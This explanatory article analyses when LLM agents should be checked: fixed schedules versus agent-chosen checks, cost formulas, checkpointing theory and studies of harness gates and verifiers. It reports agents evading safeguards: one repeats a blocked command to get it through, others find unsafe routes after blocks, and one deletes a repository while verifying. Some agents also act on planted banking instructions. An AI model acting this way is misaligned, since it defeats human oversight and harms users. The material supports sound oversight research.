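# How Much Autonomy to Give LLM Agents: Scheduled Checks and Checks the Agent Chooses

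## What does it mean for an agent to decide when its work is checked?

An LLM agent is a large language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps and chooses each step itself. Agents make mistakes, and early ones can spoil all the work that builds on them, so developers add checks, such as tests, reviews by a second model, and requests for a person's approval. Developers can schedule these checks in advance or let the agent decide when to run them.

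Suppose a user reports that a program's export function drops the last row of every spreadsheet, and an agent gets the report along with the program's code. The agent spends sixteen steps opening files and looking for the fault, six editing the code, sixteen running commands and adjusting its fix, and two tidying up and submitting the patch (the finished set of changes). Forty steps is an ordinary length for such a job. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) gave two models 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, and their runs averaged 46 and 42 steps. Someone, possibly the agent itself, must decide at which of the forty steps to test the work.

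The generator is the model that produces the work, here the one writing the fix. The verifier is whatever checks the work: a test, a program, another model, a person, or the generator rereading its own patch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has split these roles between separate agents in a system for long coding jobs, with a third agent for planning. The harness is the ordinary code around the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it as a loop that repeatedly prompts the model, handles its tool calls, and determines when the run is over. The model only outputs a command as text, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. A designer can therefore make the harness run a test without a command from the model, or refuse a command the model outputs.

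### Workflows and agents

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), in which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish workflows from agents. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the steps. For example, a model writes an outline, a program checks that the outline meets certain criteria, and only then does the model write the document. In an agent, the model decides which steps to take and how to use its tools. Schluntz and Zhang recommended workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones, where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take.

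The spreadsheet bug is open-ended in this sense, since nobody knows beforehand which files the agent will have to read. Developers can still decide beforehand when to test the agent's work, while leaving it free to choose which files to read. Even the agents of 2024 had some fixed controls, such as a maximum number of iterations, and Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* points out that many agents in production contain scripted rules such as "if the same tool fails three times, stop". In the documentation for its Agent Framework, Microsoft has developers make these choices one at a time, including when to ask a human. They can attach an approval prompt (a request that a person allow an action before the agent takes it) to a particular tool, so that it appears whenever the model tries to use that tool, or they can build a gate into the process at a defined point.

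### Three questions inside one word

An agent's autonomy over checking involves three separate questions: who decides when to check, who does the checking, and whether the agent must act on the result. Someone who calls a coding agent "more autonomous" may mean that it chooses when to test its work, that nobody else checks the work, or that it can continue after a bad result.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, used a similar division to sort 17 ways of building checks into a coding agent. Some designs only added advice on testing to the opening instructions. Others sent the agent reminders during the run, or stopped it as it tried to finish and told it to look again. In all of these designs the agent checked its own work, and only the timing and wording changed. The remaining designs gave the work to a separate critic model, which started without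 the agent's accumulated context and ran its own tests.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) requires a verdict to come from something other than the component that produced the work and, separately, requires the controlling code to enforce that verdict. A second model's review that reaches the agent as advice meets the first requirement but not the second. The paper reserves the word "verification" for checks that meet both, which excludes an agent rereading its own patch. Most researchers in this area use the word more loosely. The paper also distinguishes a gate, a check written as ordinary program logic, from a judge, a model answering a question that no gate can settle. A cap on the number of steps is neither, because it ends the run without evaluating anything.

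Checks also differ in how strictly they bind the agent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users attach hooks, small programs that the harness runs at set points, and a hook can prevent the agent from stopping until the tests pass. By default, Claude Code overrides such a hook after it has blocked eight times in a row with no tool call in between, and ends the turn with a warning. Afoud and Wu also limit the number of rejections, but when that limit is reached, their system withholds the answer and reports which stage failed.

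The answers to the three questions can vary independently, as a few versions of the bug-fixing run show.

| Who decides when | Who checks | Does the verdict bind? | What happens in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer | The agent | No | A reminder follows every edit; the agent rereads its change and continues as it sees fit |
| The designer | The program's tests | Yes | The harness runs the tests when the agent tries to finish, and sends it back if any fail |
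| The agent | A second model | No | At step 25 the agent asks for a review, which it may ignore |
| The agent | A person | Yes | The agent is unsure about a change to stored data, so it asks the user and waits |
| A separate model | That same model | Yes | The model scores each proposed action, and a low score makes the harness compare alternatives |

An agent that gets a reminder after every edit can't choose when the reminder comes, but it has full control over the outcome. An agent that chooses when to ask a person, and must then obey the answer, controls only the timing. It is hard to say which agent is more autonomous.

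Any verifier can pass faulty work or raise a false alarm by flagging correct work. Its detection rate is the share of wrong results that it flags, and the repair rate is the share of those detected errors that the agent, or someone else, then corrects.

### Three ways to time a check

Under a fixed schedule, the designer places the checks in advance, at set steps, at set stages or before set kinds of action. A check at every fifth step would give the bug-fixing run eight checks. Three of them, at steps 5, 10 and 15, would come before the agent had changed any code. One would fall among the edits, three among the tests and adjustments, and one at the end. Real runs are similarly uneven. When Zou and colleagues confined checks to the steps on which an agent was fixing code, those checks covered 9 percent of the run, compared with 41 percent when they confined them to exploration. A designer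 can improve on counting steps by tying checks to events. "After every edit" is still a fixed schedule, because the designer wrote the rule before the run began and the agent has no say in it, even though nobody knows in advance at which steps the edits will come.

With agent-chosen checking, the agent decides during the run whether and when to check its work. For example, it might make all its edits, export a sample spreadsheet at step 24 to see whether the last row survives, run the program's existing tests at step 31, and then submit the patch. Agents seem to check late when left to themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that in runs with no added prompting on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, between 6 and 14 percent of editing turns, depending on the model, were followed by a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their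 Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that ten agents on the same benchmark checked their work in more than 99 percent of runs once they had a complete solution, but missed many of the errors in it.

Instructions can change these habits drastically. In one trial, Zou and colleagues gave the agent the verifier as a tool and prompted the agent to propose varied alternatives for the verifier to choose between. The agent then used the verifier on 99 percent of its steps. Knowing that an agent decides when its work is checked is therefore very little help in predicting how many checks a run will contain.

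The third arrangement is an external trigger, a separate rule or model that decides during the run which steps to check. Zou and colleagues favour this design, using a small model with four billion parameters to score each action the agent proposes before the harness executes it. If the score falls below a threshold, the agent produces alternatives, the small model scores those too, and the harness executes the best. Otherwise, the original action goes ahead. The check compares possible next actions rather than testing finished work. In the bug-fixing run, the trigger might not fire during any of the reading, then give a low score at step 19, when the agent proposes to rewrite the whole export function to fix a one-line error. With one of the two models, the trained trigger led to a comparison on 3.4 percent of steps, or between one and two steps per bug.

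The line between a schedule and a trigger is not always clear. Zou and colleagues also tried checking only the steps in one phase of the work, such as the closing steps before the agent submits its patch. This rule resembles a schedule, but the timing of the checks depended on a model's judgement, because agents don't label their steps and the researchers used another model to classify them.

### Before, during and after execution

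The timing of a check determines what it can prevent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, distinguishes checks before, during and after execution.

A check before execution examines the whole plan before the agent acts on it. It can reject a bad plan before anything irreversible happens, but it needs a complete plan to examine. If the agent planned to rewrite the code that reads spreadsheets, a reviewer could point out that the fault is in the code that writes them. The reviewer could not catch a mistake in code the agent hasn't written yet, or in a step it improvises at step 20 when something unexpected happens. Fifteen of the 38 studies check plans before execution, and most of those require a finite process specified in advance. Dantas and colleagues put the limit of existing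 verified systems at between 5 and 30 actions, which is fewer than an agent needs to fix one ordinary bug.

Checks during execution examine each action as the agent proposes it, or at most a few steps ahead. They suit an agent that decides its steps as it goes, and they can stop a command that would delete a folder. They cannot examine actions the agent has not yet thought of, and stopping one bad action does not guarantee a good result. Dantas and colleagues discuss a study of agents handling customer transactions in which the monitor blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they found other unsafe routes after a block. This is a single study in a narrow setting, and Dantas and colleagues call for replication.

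After execution, a verifier can examine the complete record of the run. This check is useful for audits and for learning, but it comes too late to prevent harm during the run. That limitation matters less for the spreadsheet bug if the agent works on a copy of the code, because a test after step 40 still happens before somebody merges the patch and it reaches users.

Some steps can't easily be undone. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent told to verify its work deleted a code repository to set up another test. This also removed a script that the deployment depended on. The agent tried to rebuild what it had lost but failed the task, which the same model had passed without the instructions to verify. A check before the deletion could have prevented the failure, which a test at the end could only detect. Similarly, a Claude Code hook can block an action if it runs beforehand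 but can't undo the action if it runs afterwards.

### The trade-off

A fixed schedule doesn't rely on the agent to notice when it has gone wrong. But it spends effort on unnecessary checks, like the three that happen before the agent has edited the code. How much this matters depends on how much effort each check takes. Spacing the checks further apart saves effort but gives each mistake more time to spread.

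An agent that chooses when to check its work could run a single test right after the edit it is least sure of, a moment no designer could have picked in advance. *LocalAgent* (2026), a system for judging fine-grained consistency, tries to train this judgment. It rewards a model for calling its verifier on examples where a call is likely to help and for holding back on others, on the grounds that hand-written rules cope poorly with varied cases. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested models on rules from a working credit agent and found that they overstated what a verifier could check. The paper concludes that people in regulated fields should settle that boundary in advance. The rates of overstatement are uncertain because they rest on only 24 rules, but every model erred in the same direction. An agent that runs its own checks needs to know what a verifier can check as well as when to call it,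 and these are different skills.

When an agent decides when its work is checked, that decision depends on the same judgement that is in doubt. An agent that misread a bug at step 12 has no particular reason to suspect at step 22 that its fix needs a test. Much therefore depends on the agent's reliability, meaning how consistently it gets a given kind of task right, as distinct from its best performance. An external trigger can set the timing instead, but then somebody has to trust the trigger.

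## When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worth making only if the errors it removes would have cost more than the check itself, whether the check is scheduled or chosen by the agent. A single inequality is enough to decide whether to make one check, and a slightly longer calculation gives the best spacing for a series.

### A single check

Suppose the agent has just finished its change to the export function. Let p be the chance that the change is wrong, d the detection rate, r the repair rate, and L the loss if an error stays in. A check helps only if there is an error, the verifier flags it, and the agent or someone else then fixes it, so on average it saves p·d·r·L. The check itself costs c. If the change was right, which has probability 1 − p, the verifier may still raise a false alarm. It does so with probability f and causes harm H, for instance because the agent rewrites code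 that worked. The check is worth running when

p·d·r·L − (1 − p)·f·H > c

In this illustration, the check takes 2 minutes of a developer's time and a missed bug wastes 100. The verifier flags 60 percent of wrong changes, and the agent repairs half of those. It also raises a false alarm on one correct change in ten, which wastes 5 minutes. The check then breaks even when p, the chance that the change is wrong, is about 8 percent, so an agent that gets this kind of fix wrong 5 percent of the time should skip it. If a missed bug would waste 1,000 minutes, the break-even point falls to about 0.8 percent, and the same agent should run the check.

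Solving for p gives a break-even point of (c + f·H) / (d·r·L + f·H). The detection rate d is multiplied by the repair rate r, so a verifier that catches most errors is of little use to an agent that can't repair them. If the agent repaired only a tenth of the flagged errors, the break-even point would rise from 8 percent to 38 percent.

False alarms matter more as agents improve, because more of the work under review is correct. Even if the check in the first example were free, it would break even only at an error rate of 1.6 percent. Below that rate, its false alarms would do more harm than its catches do good.

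### How far apart should checks be?

A 40-step run needs a series of checks. To find the best spacing, assume that each step goes wrong independently with probability p, that errors are found only at checks, and that checks are always correct. After a failed check, the agent returns to the last good point and redoes the whole block of steps since then. From here on, c is measured in steps, so c = 1 means that a check takes as much effort as one ordinary step.

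One attempt at a block of k steps costs k + c, including the check. All k steps are right with probability (1 − p)^k, so the agent needs 1/(1 − p)^k attempts on average, and each useful step costs

(k + c) / (k·(1 − p)^k)

For small p this is close to 1 + c/k + p·k. The middle term is the cost of checking, which shrinks as the checks move apart, and the last is the cost of redone work, which grows. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at k = √(c/p). With c = 1, the exact costs look like this:

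| Steps between checks | Cost per useful step, p = 1% | Cost per useful step, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 1.28 | 1.07 |
| 31 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 1.12 |

At an error rate of 1 percent, the best interval between checks is 9 or 10 steps, which are equally good. With four evenly spaced checks, the expected effort for the 40-step bug fix would be equivalent to about 49 steps, compared with 61 for a single check at the end and 81 for a check after every step. At 0.1 percent, the best interval is about 31 steps. The best interval is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors needs checks about a third as often.

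Cost also changes little near the ideal checking frequency. At an error rate of 1 percent, checking twice or half as often as the ideal adds only about 4 to 6 percent to the cost. A designer can therefore misjudge the error rate by a factor of four without adding much cost.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved an exact version of the rule in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*: the best k is ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β is −ln(1 − p). They also tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers. The model got 4.9 percent of steps wrong, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. A check used 0.874 times the resources of a solving step, so the formula gives an interval of 3.8 steps between checks. Using a decision rule fixed in advance, the researchers chose to check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy used the fewest resources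 of those that met their reliability target. It failed once and used the equivalent of 25.2 solving steps per chain, exactly as forecast.

The test suits the formula unusually well because an ordinary program could make the check easy by combining the arithmetic of a whole block into one sum. Nobody can write such a program for a spreadsheet bug. But the forecast held even though the formula assumes a constant p and the model's error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another.

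### An older problem in computing

Operators of large computers have faced nearly the same question for half a century. A long calculation may crash, so the machine periodically saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after a crash. In 1974 John Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, put the best interval at √(2·C·M), where C is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. Young's example was an IBM 360/50 installation that failed every 14.72 hours on average and took 15 seconds to save, which gives a best interval of about 21 minutes.

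With 1/p in place of M, Young's interval is √(2c/p), about 1.4 times the agent's √(c/p). Young assumed that the operator notices a failure at once. A crash can happen at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys half an interval of work. An agent's error gives no such signal, so the agent keeps working until the next check and loses the whole block. Because each error wastes twice as much work as a crash, the agent's checks should be closer together.

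Computer scientists call errors of the second kind silent errors. They include flipped bits that corrupt a calculation without stopping it. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, derived a single formula for a machine that suffers both kinds:

√(2(V + C) / (λF + 2λS))

Here V is the time a verification takes, λF is the rate of crashes and λS is the rate of silent errors. The formula doubles λS for the reason just given. With no crashes, the 2s cancel and the formula reduces to the agent's, with V + C as the total time for a check.

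These square-root rules are approximations for when failures are rare and saves are quick. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, simulated a machine that failed every 15 minutes and took five minutes to save, and the simple model broke down completely. Agents can face similar conditions. In the arithmetic test, when a check takes as much work as 16 steps, the square-root rule gives an interval of 18 steps, while the exact formula gives between 11 and 12.

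This literature also separates saving from checking, which the agent formula treats as one event. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) modelled a machine that keeps its three latest saved copies and detects silent errors only after a delay. When the machine saved roughly every 100 minutes, the chance that an error would outlast all three copies during a ten-day job was 1 in 2,617. Faster storage made it efficient to save at intervals of less than 35 minutes, but the chance rose to about one half, because more frequent saving leaves less time to detect an error before the last good copy is overwritten. A coding agent that saves its work after every edit, keeps only a few versions and seldom runs the tests could lose its last good version in the same way.

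Their remedy was to verify the work just before a save, so that at least one copy is always sound. When saving takes very little time, a machine can also save several times per verification, though after an error it has to test the unverified copies one by one until it finds a good one. With six-second saves and 100-second verifications, three saves per verification worked best, but the gain was small.

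### When do chosen checks beat evenly spaced ones?

How much an agent can gain by choosing its own checks depends on whether a check examines one step or all the work so far.

An agent might take 1,000 steps, get 10 wrong, and have 100 checks, each covering a single step. We assume for now that checking a faulty step always exposes the error. Evenly spaced checks cover a tenth of the steps, so they should catch about one of the 10 errors. If the agent chooses which steps to check and its choices include half of the faulty ones, it catches five. If its choices are unrelated to where the errors are, it should catch about one, the same as the schedule. If it is most confident about exactly the steps it gets wrong, it checks other steps and catches fewer than one on average.

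There is a gain only if the error rate is higher among the checked steps than among all steps. In the good case above, the rate is 5 percent among checked steps, 1 percent overall, and about 0.6 percent among unchecked steps.

With the earlier verifier and a loss of 1,000 minutes, a check breaks even at an error rate of about 0.8 percent. At the rates above, an evenly spaced check, with an error rate of 1 percent, saves a net half minute. A chosen check saves more than 12 minutes, and the steps the agent doesn't choose aren't worth checking. With a loss of 100 minutes, the break-even rate is 8 percent, and both kinds of check take more time than they save. To reach 8 percent with 100 checks, the agent would have to pick out more than 80 percent of its own errors.

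Models start some checks that have little to do with where the errors are. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a study of written reasoning rather than tool use, reports that models often recheck intermediate results when a recheck rarely changes anything. The researchers' method looks up how similar past rechecks turned out and discourages the model from repeating the kinds that almost never found an error. This is an external trigger based on past results, though it cancels checks rather than starting them.

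A designer can also meet the condition with a fixed rule that requires no judgement during the run. If most of the errors in the bug fix arise in the six editing steps, checking after every edit covers most of the errors while checking only 15 percent of the steps. Agent-chosen checking has to do better than this kind of rule, as well as better than checking at fixed step intervals. An external trigger that uses a separate model to score every step, like the one Zou and colleagues used, also has to justify the extra computation, which it adds even to the steps it passes.

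Some checks cover all the work so far. If the agent runs the program's full set of tests at step 31, it tests every edit made before then, so a check can still catch an error that the previous one came too early to catch. Evenly spaced checks then find errors late, rather than missing nine in ten, and good timing saves only the work that the agent would otherwise do on top of a mistake. At an error rate of 1 percent, an agent that noticed every mistake as it made it, and checked only then, would use about 1.02 units of work per useful step. With the best fixed schedule, it would use 1.22. Perfect judgement would save about a sixth of the total work at that error rate, and only about 6 percent at an error rate of 0.1 percent.

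The two kinds of check also work well together. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each step takes one unit of work and fails 5 percent of the time. Checking a single step takes 0.2 units, but the check passes 1 percent of wrong steps and rejects 5 percent of right ones. Checking a whole block takes 2 units and is always accurate. Block checks alone, about every five steps, bring the total to 1.81 units per step. Step checks alone, two for each step, bring it to 1.63 but leave up to a 5 percent chance of an error somewhere in a run of 1,020 steps. One step check per step plus a block check every 51 steps brings it to 1.41 and leaves no errors.

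### Where the assumptions fail

The spacing formula treats errors as independent. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this calculation only as a baseline, because an agent may recover from a mistake and errors may depend on one another.

Success rates on long tasks have been both lower and higher than independent errors would imply. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8 percent of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, independent errors would imply a success rate of 33 percent, but the model completed 22 percent. Averaged over all ten models, success fell from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 50.5 percent on long ones, which is above the 34 percent that the same calculation gives for the average. *The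 Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that independence is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

Errors come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that a software engineering agent's next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. Young noticed something similar in 1974 and attributed it to people thinking they had fixed the cause of a failure when they hadn't.

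When errors cluster, the p in the formula should be the chance of a first error, because redoing a whole block removes the first mistake and all those that followed from it. For the software agents, p is 3 percent, which gives an interval of about 5 steps when a check takes as much work as one step. Over a long run without repairs, the two rates imply that nearly 5 percent of all steps would be wrong. A designer who used that average as p would check every 4 steps, which is slightly too often.

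Clustering also makes it doubtful that the agent starts fresh after a failed check, as the formula assumes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their own earlier errors are in their context, and that telling a model to verify its work did not fully fix this. Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, but on a task where the older turns didn't matter. So if a harness restores the code but leaves the failed attempt in the model's context, the second attempt may have a higher p than the first.

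Dependence is less of a problem if the error rate stays within known limits. Zhao and colleagues proved that if the chance of a first error always lies between two bounds, whatever happened earlier, the true cost lies between the formula's values at those bounds. With a check every 10 steps and an error rate between 0.5 and 2 percent, the cost is between 1.16 and 1.35 per useful step.

When the riskier steps are known in advance, even spacing is no longer the best schedule. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) gave each step its own error rate and worked backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that took the least of a person's time. In their model, the person looks through the steps since the last check until they find the first error, and the agent redoes the work only from there. This avoids repeating good steps but adds search time. If inspecting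 a step takes as long as redoing it, searching and redoing together take about as long as redoing the whole block. In a trial with 48 people and simulated agents, schedules from the model cut completion time by 13.54 percent compared with a single check at the end.

The formula also assumes that a check takes the same time and effort however much work it covers. This is roughly true of a set of tests that takes the same time to run whatever has changed, but not of a reviewer who reads every step. Zhao and colleagues show that if the effort rises in strict proportion to the number of steps, batching saves nothing and the best interval is a single step. The square-root rule applies only when each check has some fixed overhead, such as starting up the test environment or interrupting a person.

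Imperfect checks are a bigger problem for the formula. In *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, Tremodeux, Benoit and colleagues (2025) note that a verified checkpoint requires a detector that never misses an error. Suppose instead that each check in the 40-step run examines only its own block and catches 60 percent of faulty ones, with no false alarms. About 15 percent of runs still finish with a hidden error, whether there are four checks or 40, one after every step. Checking more often reduces the amount of work redone, but it doesn't help the verifier detect errors it would otherwise miss.

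A second check of each block would cut the 15 percent to between 6 and 7 percent if it missed errors independently of the first. Two passes by the same model may well miss the same errors, and then the second adds much less. Checks of all the work so far give an early error several chances to be found and an error in the last block only one, but the extra chances also help less if the checks tend to miss the same errors.

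Finally, some steps can't be undone. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), which tested models as judges of agents on computers and websites, gives the example of deleting a file. The spacing formula doesn't apply to such a step, because there is no earlier state to return to. The break-even rule still applies, but the repair rate r depends on when the check happens. It is close to zero after the deletion and close to one before it, when the repair is just not running the command. If losing the file would set the work back 10,000 minutes, using the verifier from the first example before each deletion breaks even at an error rate of 0.04 percent, or one deletion in 2,400. Because this threshold is so low, a designer may as well check every deletion rather than ask the agent which ones look risky.

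## What can a fixed schedule guarantee?

If a designer programs the harness to run a check before every deletion, the check runs even when the model judges the command safe, and the harness can log every result. An instruction in the prompt to check first can't guarantee this, because the agent may skip the check. Coding products also use checks run by the harness to review commands automatically, and some app-building systems use them to evaluate each stage of the work.

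Code can guarantee that a check happens and that the agent can't override the result, but whether the check finds the error depends on the verifier.

### Making a verdict binding

A verifier's verdict binds the agent only if the harness enforces it, as Afoud and Wu require. They also want each verifier to check only one level of the task, such as a single edit or the overall plan, so that a rejection shows at which level the fault arose.

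They illustrate the design with a program whose timestamps lose their time zone. The fix needs one edit to the code that writes timestamps and another to the code that reads them. After each edit, the harness runs the tests for that edit. Both edits pass, but the full test suite then fails in three places that still rely on the old format. Since the edits fail only in combination, the harness sends the agent back to its plan rather than to its latest edit. If the same gate rejects an edit three times, the run ends with a message that identifies the edit and the reason, and the harness keeps the work it has already accepted.

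Afoud and Wu have not built this version yet. Their pilot study tested a simpler one with a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) and five questions that each require a chain of four facts. Without checks, the agent answered none of the questions in 10 runs. It hit the limit of 12 steps every time, and when the researchers removed the limit, it called the same tool until the model's provider cut it off. With checks, it answered correctly in eight of 10 runs and declined to answer in the other two.

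This evidence is weaker than it seems because the second set of five runs repeated the first exactly, so the result is effectively four questions answered out of five. The version with checks also included a guard against repeating the same action, which alone might have prevented the endless loops. The pilot shows that ordinary code can make a stuck agent stop and give a reason, but it can't show how much the checks improved the answers.

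It also produced an error that passed every check. In a version with a planning stage, one question required the agent to identify an Italian navigator, and a badly planned second step led it to the wrong man. The checks confirmed only that the result was a person's name and that it appeared in a source, so the next step used the wrong name.

### Which moments does a schedule have to cover?

Even a perfect verifier can't stop a mistake if it runs at the wrong time. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) identify when it must run for customer-service agents, which have to follow company procedures. They assume that the verifier never errs and that its verdicts are always enforced. Under these assumptions, a schedule keeps the agent within the procedure on every possible run if and only if the verifier runs before every action that could be the agent's first departure from it.

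If the schedule covers all such actions, the verifier blocks each departure before it happens, so the run never leaves the procedure. If the schedule misses one, the agent can follow the procedure up to that action and then depart from it unchecked. A later check can block further actions but can't put the earlier steps in the right order.

This matters most when the order of steps is part of the policy. A phone company's agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which setting to change, and confirm that the change worked. The customer makes the change on their own phone, so a check that runs only when the agent alters an account would never run. Kang and colleagues classified the requirements in three sets of policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The order of steps mattered in 27 of 50 requirements for the telecom company, but in two of 43 for an airline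 and one of 28 for a shop.

Their system, PolicyGuide, runs a model as verifier before the agent replies to each customer message. The verifier follows a flowchart of the policy, records how far each request has progressed, and gives the agent the next step. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of telecom tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 19 to 61 percent. With a verifier that checked only account changes, the share was 20 percent. PolicyGuide raised the share from 46 to 62 percent on airline tasks, but the gain on retail tasks was under two points and not statistically significant. One would expect this pattern from the theorem, since a check at account changes misses little when the order of steps hardly matters.

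The researchers also tested the agent with the flowchart in its prompt and no outside verifier. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the agent completed 13 on every one of four attempts, compared with 10 without the flowchart and 27 with the full system. On 40 retail tasks, it completed 14 with the flowchart and 23 without it. Putting the procedure in the prompt was a poor substitute for having an outside verifier keep track of it.

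PolicyGuide does not meet the conditions of its own theorem, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The agent can take several actions between two messages from the customer, so some departures fall between checks. Its verdicts are also mostly advice. The harness blocks the first unauthorised account change after each customer message, but an agent that immediately repeats the command can get it through. In a separate audit of telecom runs, 56 percent both succeeded and followed every required step in order, compared with 17.5 percent without PolicyGuide.

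### Rules or a model as verifier

The verifier in a fixed schedule can be ordinary code. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a model once, in advance, to translate a company's written policy into rules. A program then tests every proposed tool call against those rules. The program takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent can't get a change approved by claiming that the customer agreed to it.

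Yu and colleagues compared this gate with a model that reads the whole conversation before each proposed change. They based that check on an existing system, PolicyGuard. In each condition, an agent using Gemma 4 26B attempted 50 airline tasks five times each, for a total of 250 simulations.

| Verifier | Success on a single attempt | Success on all five attempts | Average time per simulation | Verifier's model calls |
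|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 20.0% | 20.1 s | 0 |
| Rules in code | 47.6% | 32.0% | 21.3 s | 0 |
| Model | 47.2% | 38.0% | 37.1 s | 347 |

The two verifiers did not differ significantly on either measure of success, but the simulations with the model verifier took 74 percent longer. With only 50 tasks, the comparison could have missed a real difference, particularly on success in all five attempts, where the model verifier was six points ahead. The results also depended on which model did the verifying. With a locally run model, success in all five attempts fell to 16 percent, significantly lower than with the rule-based verifier.

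The rules were very effective against the violations they covered. They cut the share of the agent's booking changes that violated the policy from 66.3 percent to 2.6 percent, counting only the part of the policy that an independent set of hand-written rules could test. The agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, because the gate refused 226 attempts, mostly for lack of customer confirmation.

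But code also enforces a mistaken rule consistently. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows cabin upgrades that keep the same flights, and the compiled rule refused some of those upgrades. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. In a retail test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses that had never been turned into rules.

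Worse errors occur without screening. The model turned a clause requiring the agent to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that point. When Yu and colleagues switched off their automatic screening, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work.

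In tests with malicious instructions planted in banking documents, the gate blocked only what its rules prohibited. The agent tried to use the attacker's account number or password in 183 of 432 runs with the gate, and the gate stopped it every time. In 15 runs, however, the agent sent an unrequested payment to someone already in the customer's transaction history, because the rules allowed payments to known recipients.

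### Splitting one judgement into many checks

Most coding tasks don't come with a policy that a model can turn into rules. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models instead work out what to check for each task, and code determines the final verdict. The system divides the verification among six model roles, none of which can approve a solution by itself.

For the spreadsheet bug, the process would start after the agent finishes. A model reads the record of the run and extracts the claims that the fix depends on, such as "the loop stopped one row early" and "the exported file now contains every row". It does this before any checks run, so their results can't influence which claims it lists. Another model turns each claim into conditions to test. For the final claim, that the task is complete, this model sees only the task description and basic information about the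 starting files, so the agent can't narrow the goal to something easier, such as passing the existing tests.

A critic then looks for a situation in which all the conditions hold but the claim is false, or in which the claim is true but a condition fails. If it finds one, the conditions need revision. For each remaining condition, one model proposes a test, another runs it, and a third checks whether the test was adequate and whether the second model ran it properly.

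Ordinary code combines the results. Conclusive evidence against any essential condition makes the final claim "refuted". If every condition holds, the claim is "verified", or "supported" when some of the evidence is weaker. If some conditions can't be tested in the available environment and the rest hold, it is "partial". A crash, a timeout or a failed review counts as no evidence, which leaves the claim "unverified". The agent's own record of the run is never enough to pass the work, because at least one check must examine the files the agent delivered.

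Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose among finished runs. On 36 command-line tasks where some of five recorded runs had passed and others had failed, it picked a passing run 30 times, compared with 24 for a method in which the same model scored the runs. They then attached the verifier to a working agent. With it, the agent solved 11 of 12 advanced mathematics problems, up from eight, and 73 of 87 command-line tasks, up from 63. It also reproduced 45 of 50 software vulnerabilities, up from 37. On one of the mathematics problems, the agent's first answer was wrong by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for ordinary numerical calculation to detect. The verifier showed by analysis that it was wrong, and the agent then found the right answer.

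Each task ran only once with the verifier and once without, so chance may account for part of the gains. With the verifier, the agent solved 16 command-line tasks that it had failed without it, but failed six that it had solved. The gains also don't all come from a fixed schedule. In these live tests, the agent submitted its own claims as it worked. On the mathematics and command-line tasks, the harness also sent the agent back, up to three times, if it tried to finish without a certificate from the verifier. The vulnerability tasks had no such rule, so the agent decided when to ask for a verdict.

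The code that computes the verdict applies its rules exactly, but models still handle the evidence. In one task, the agent had to find the document fifth most similar to a query. It ranked the documents wrongly, and the verifier accepted that ranking as evidence and passed the answer. A stronger model in the verifier's roles avoided this mistake. But both models passed a faulty database repair after checking its contents against the agent's own repaired copy.

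### Two fixed loops on hard problems

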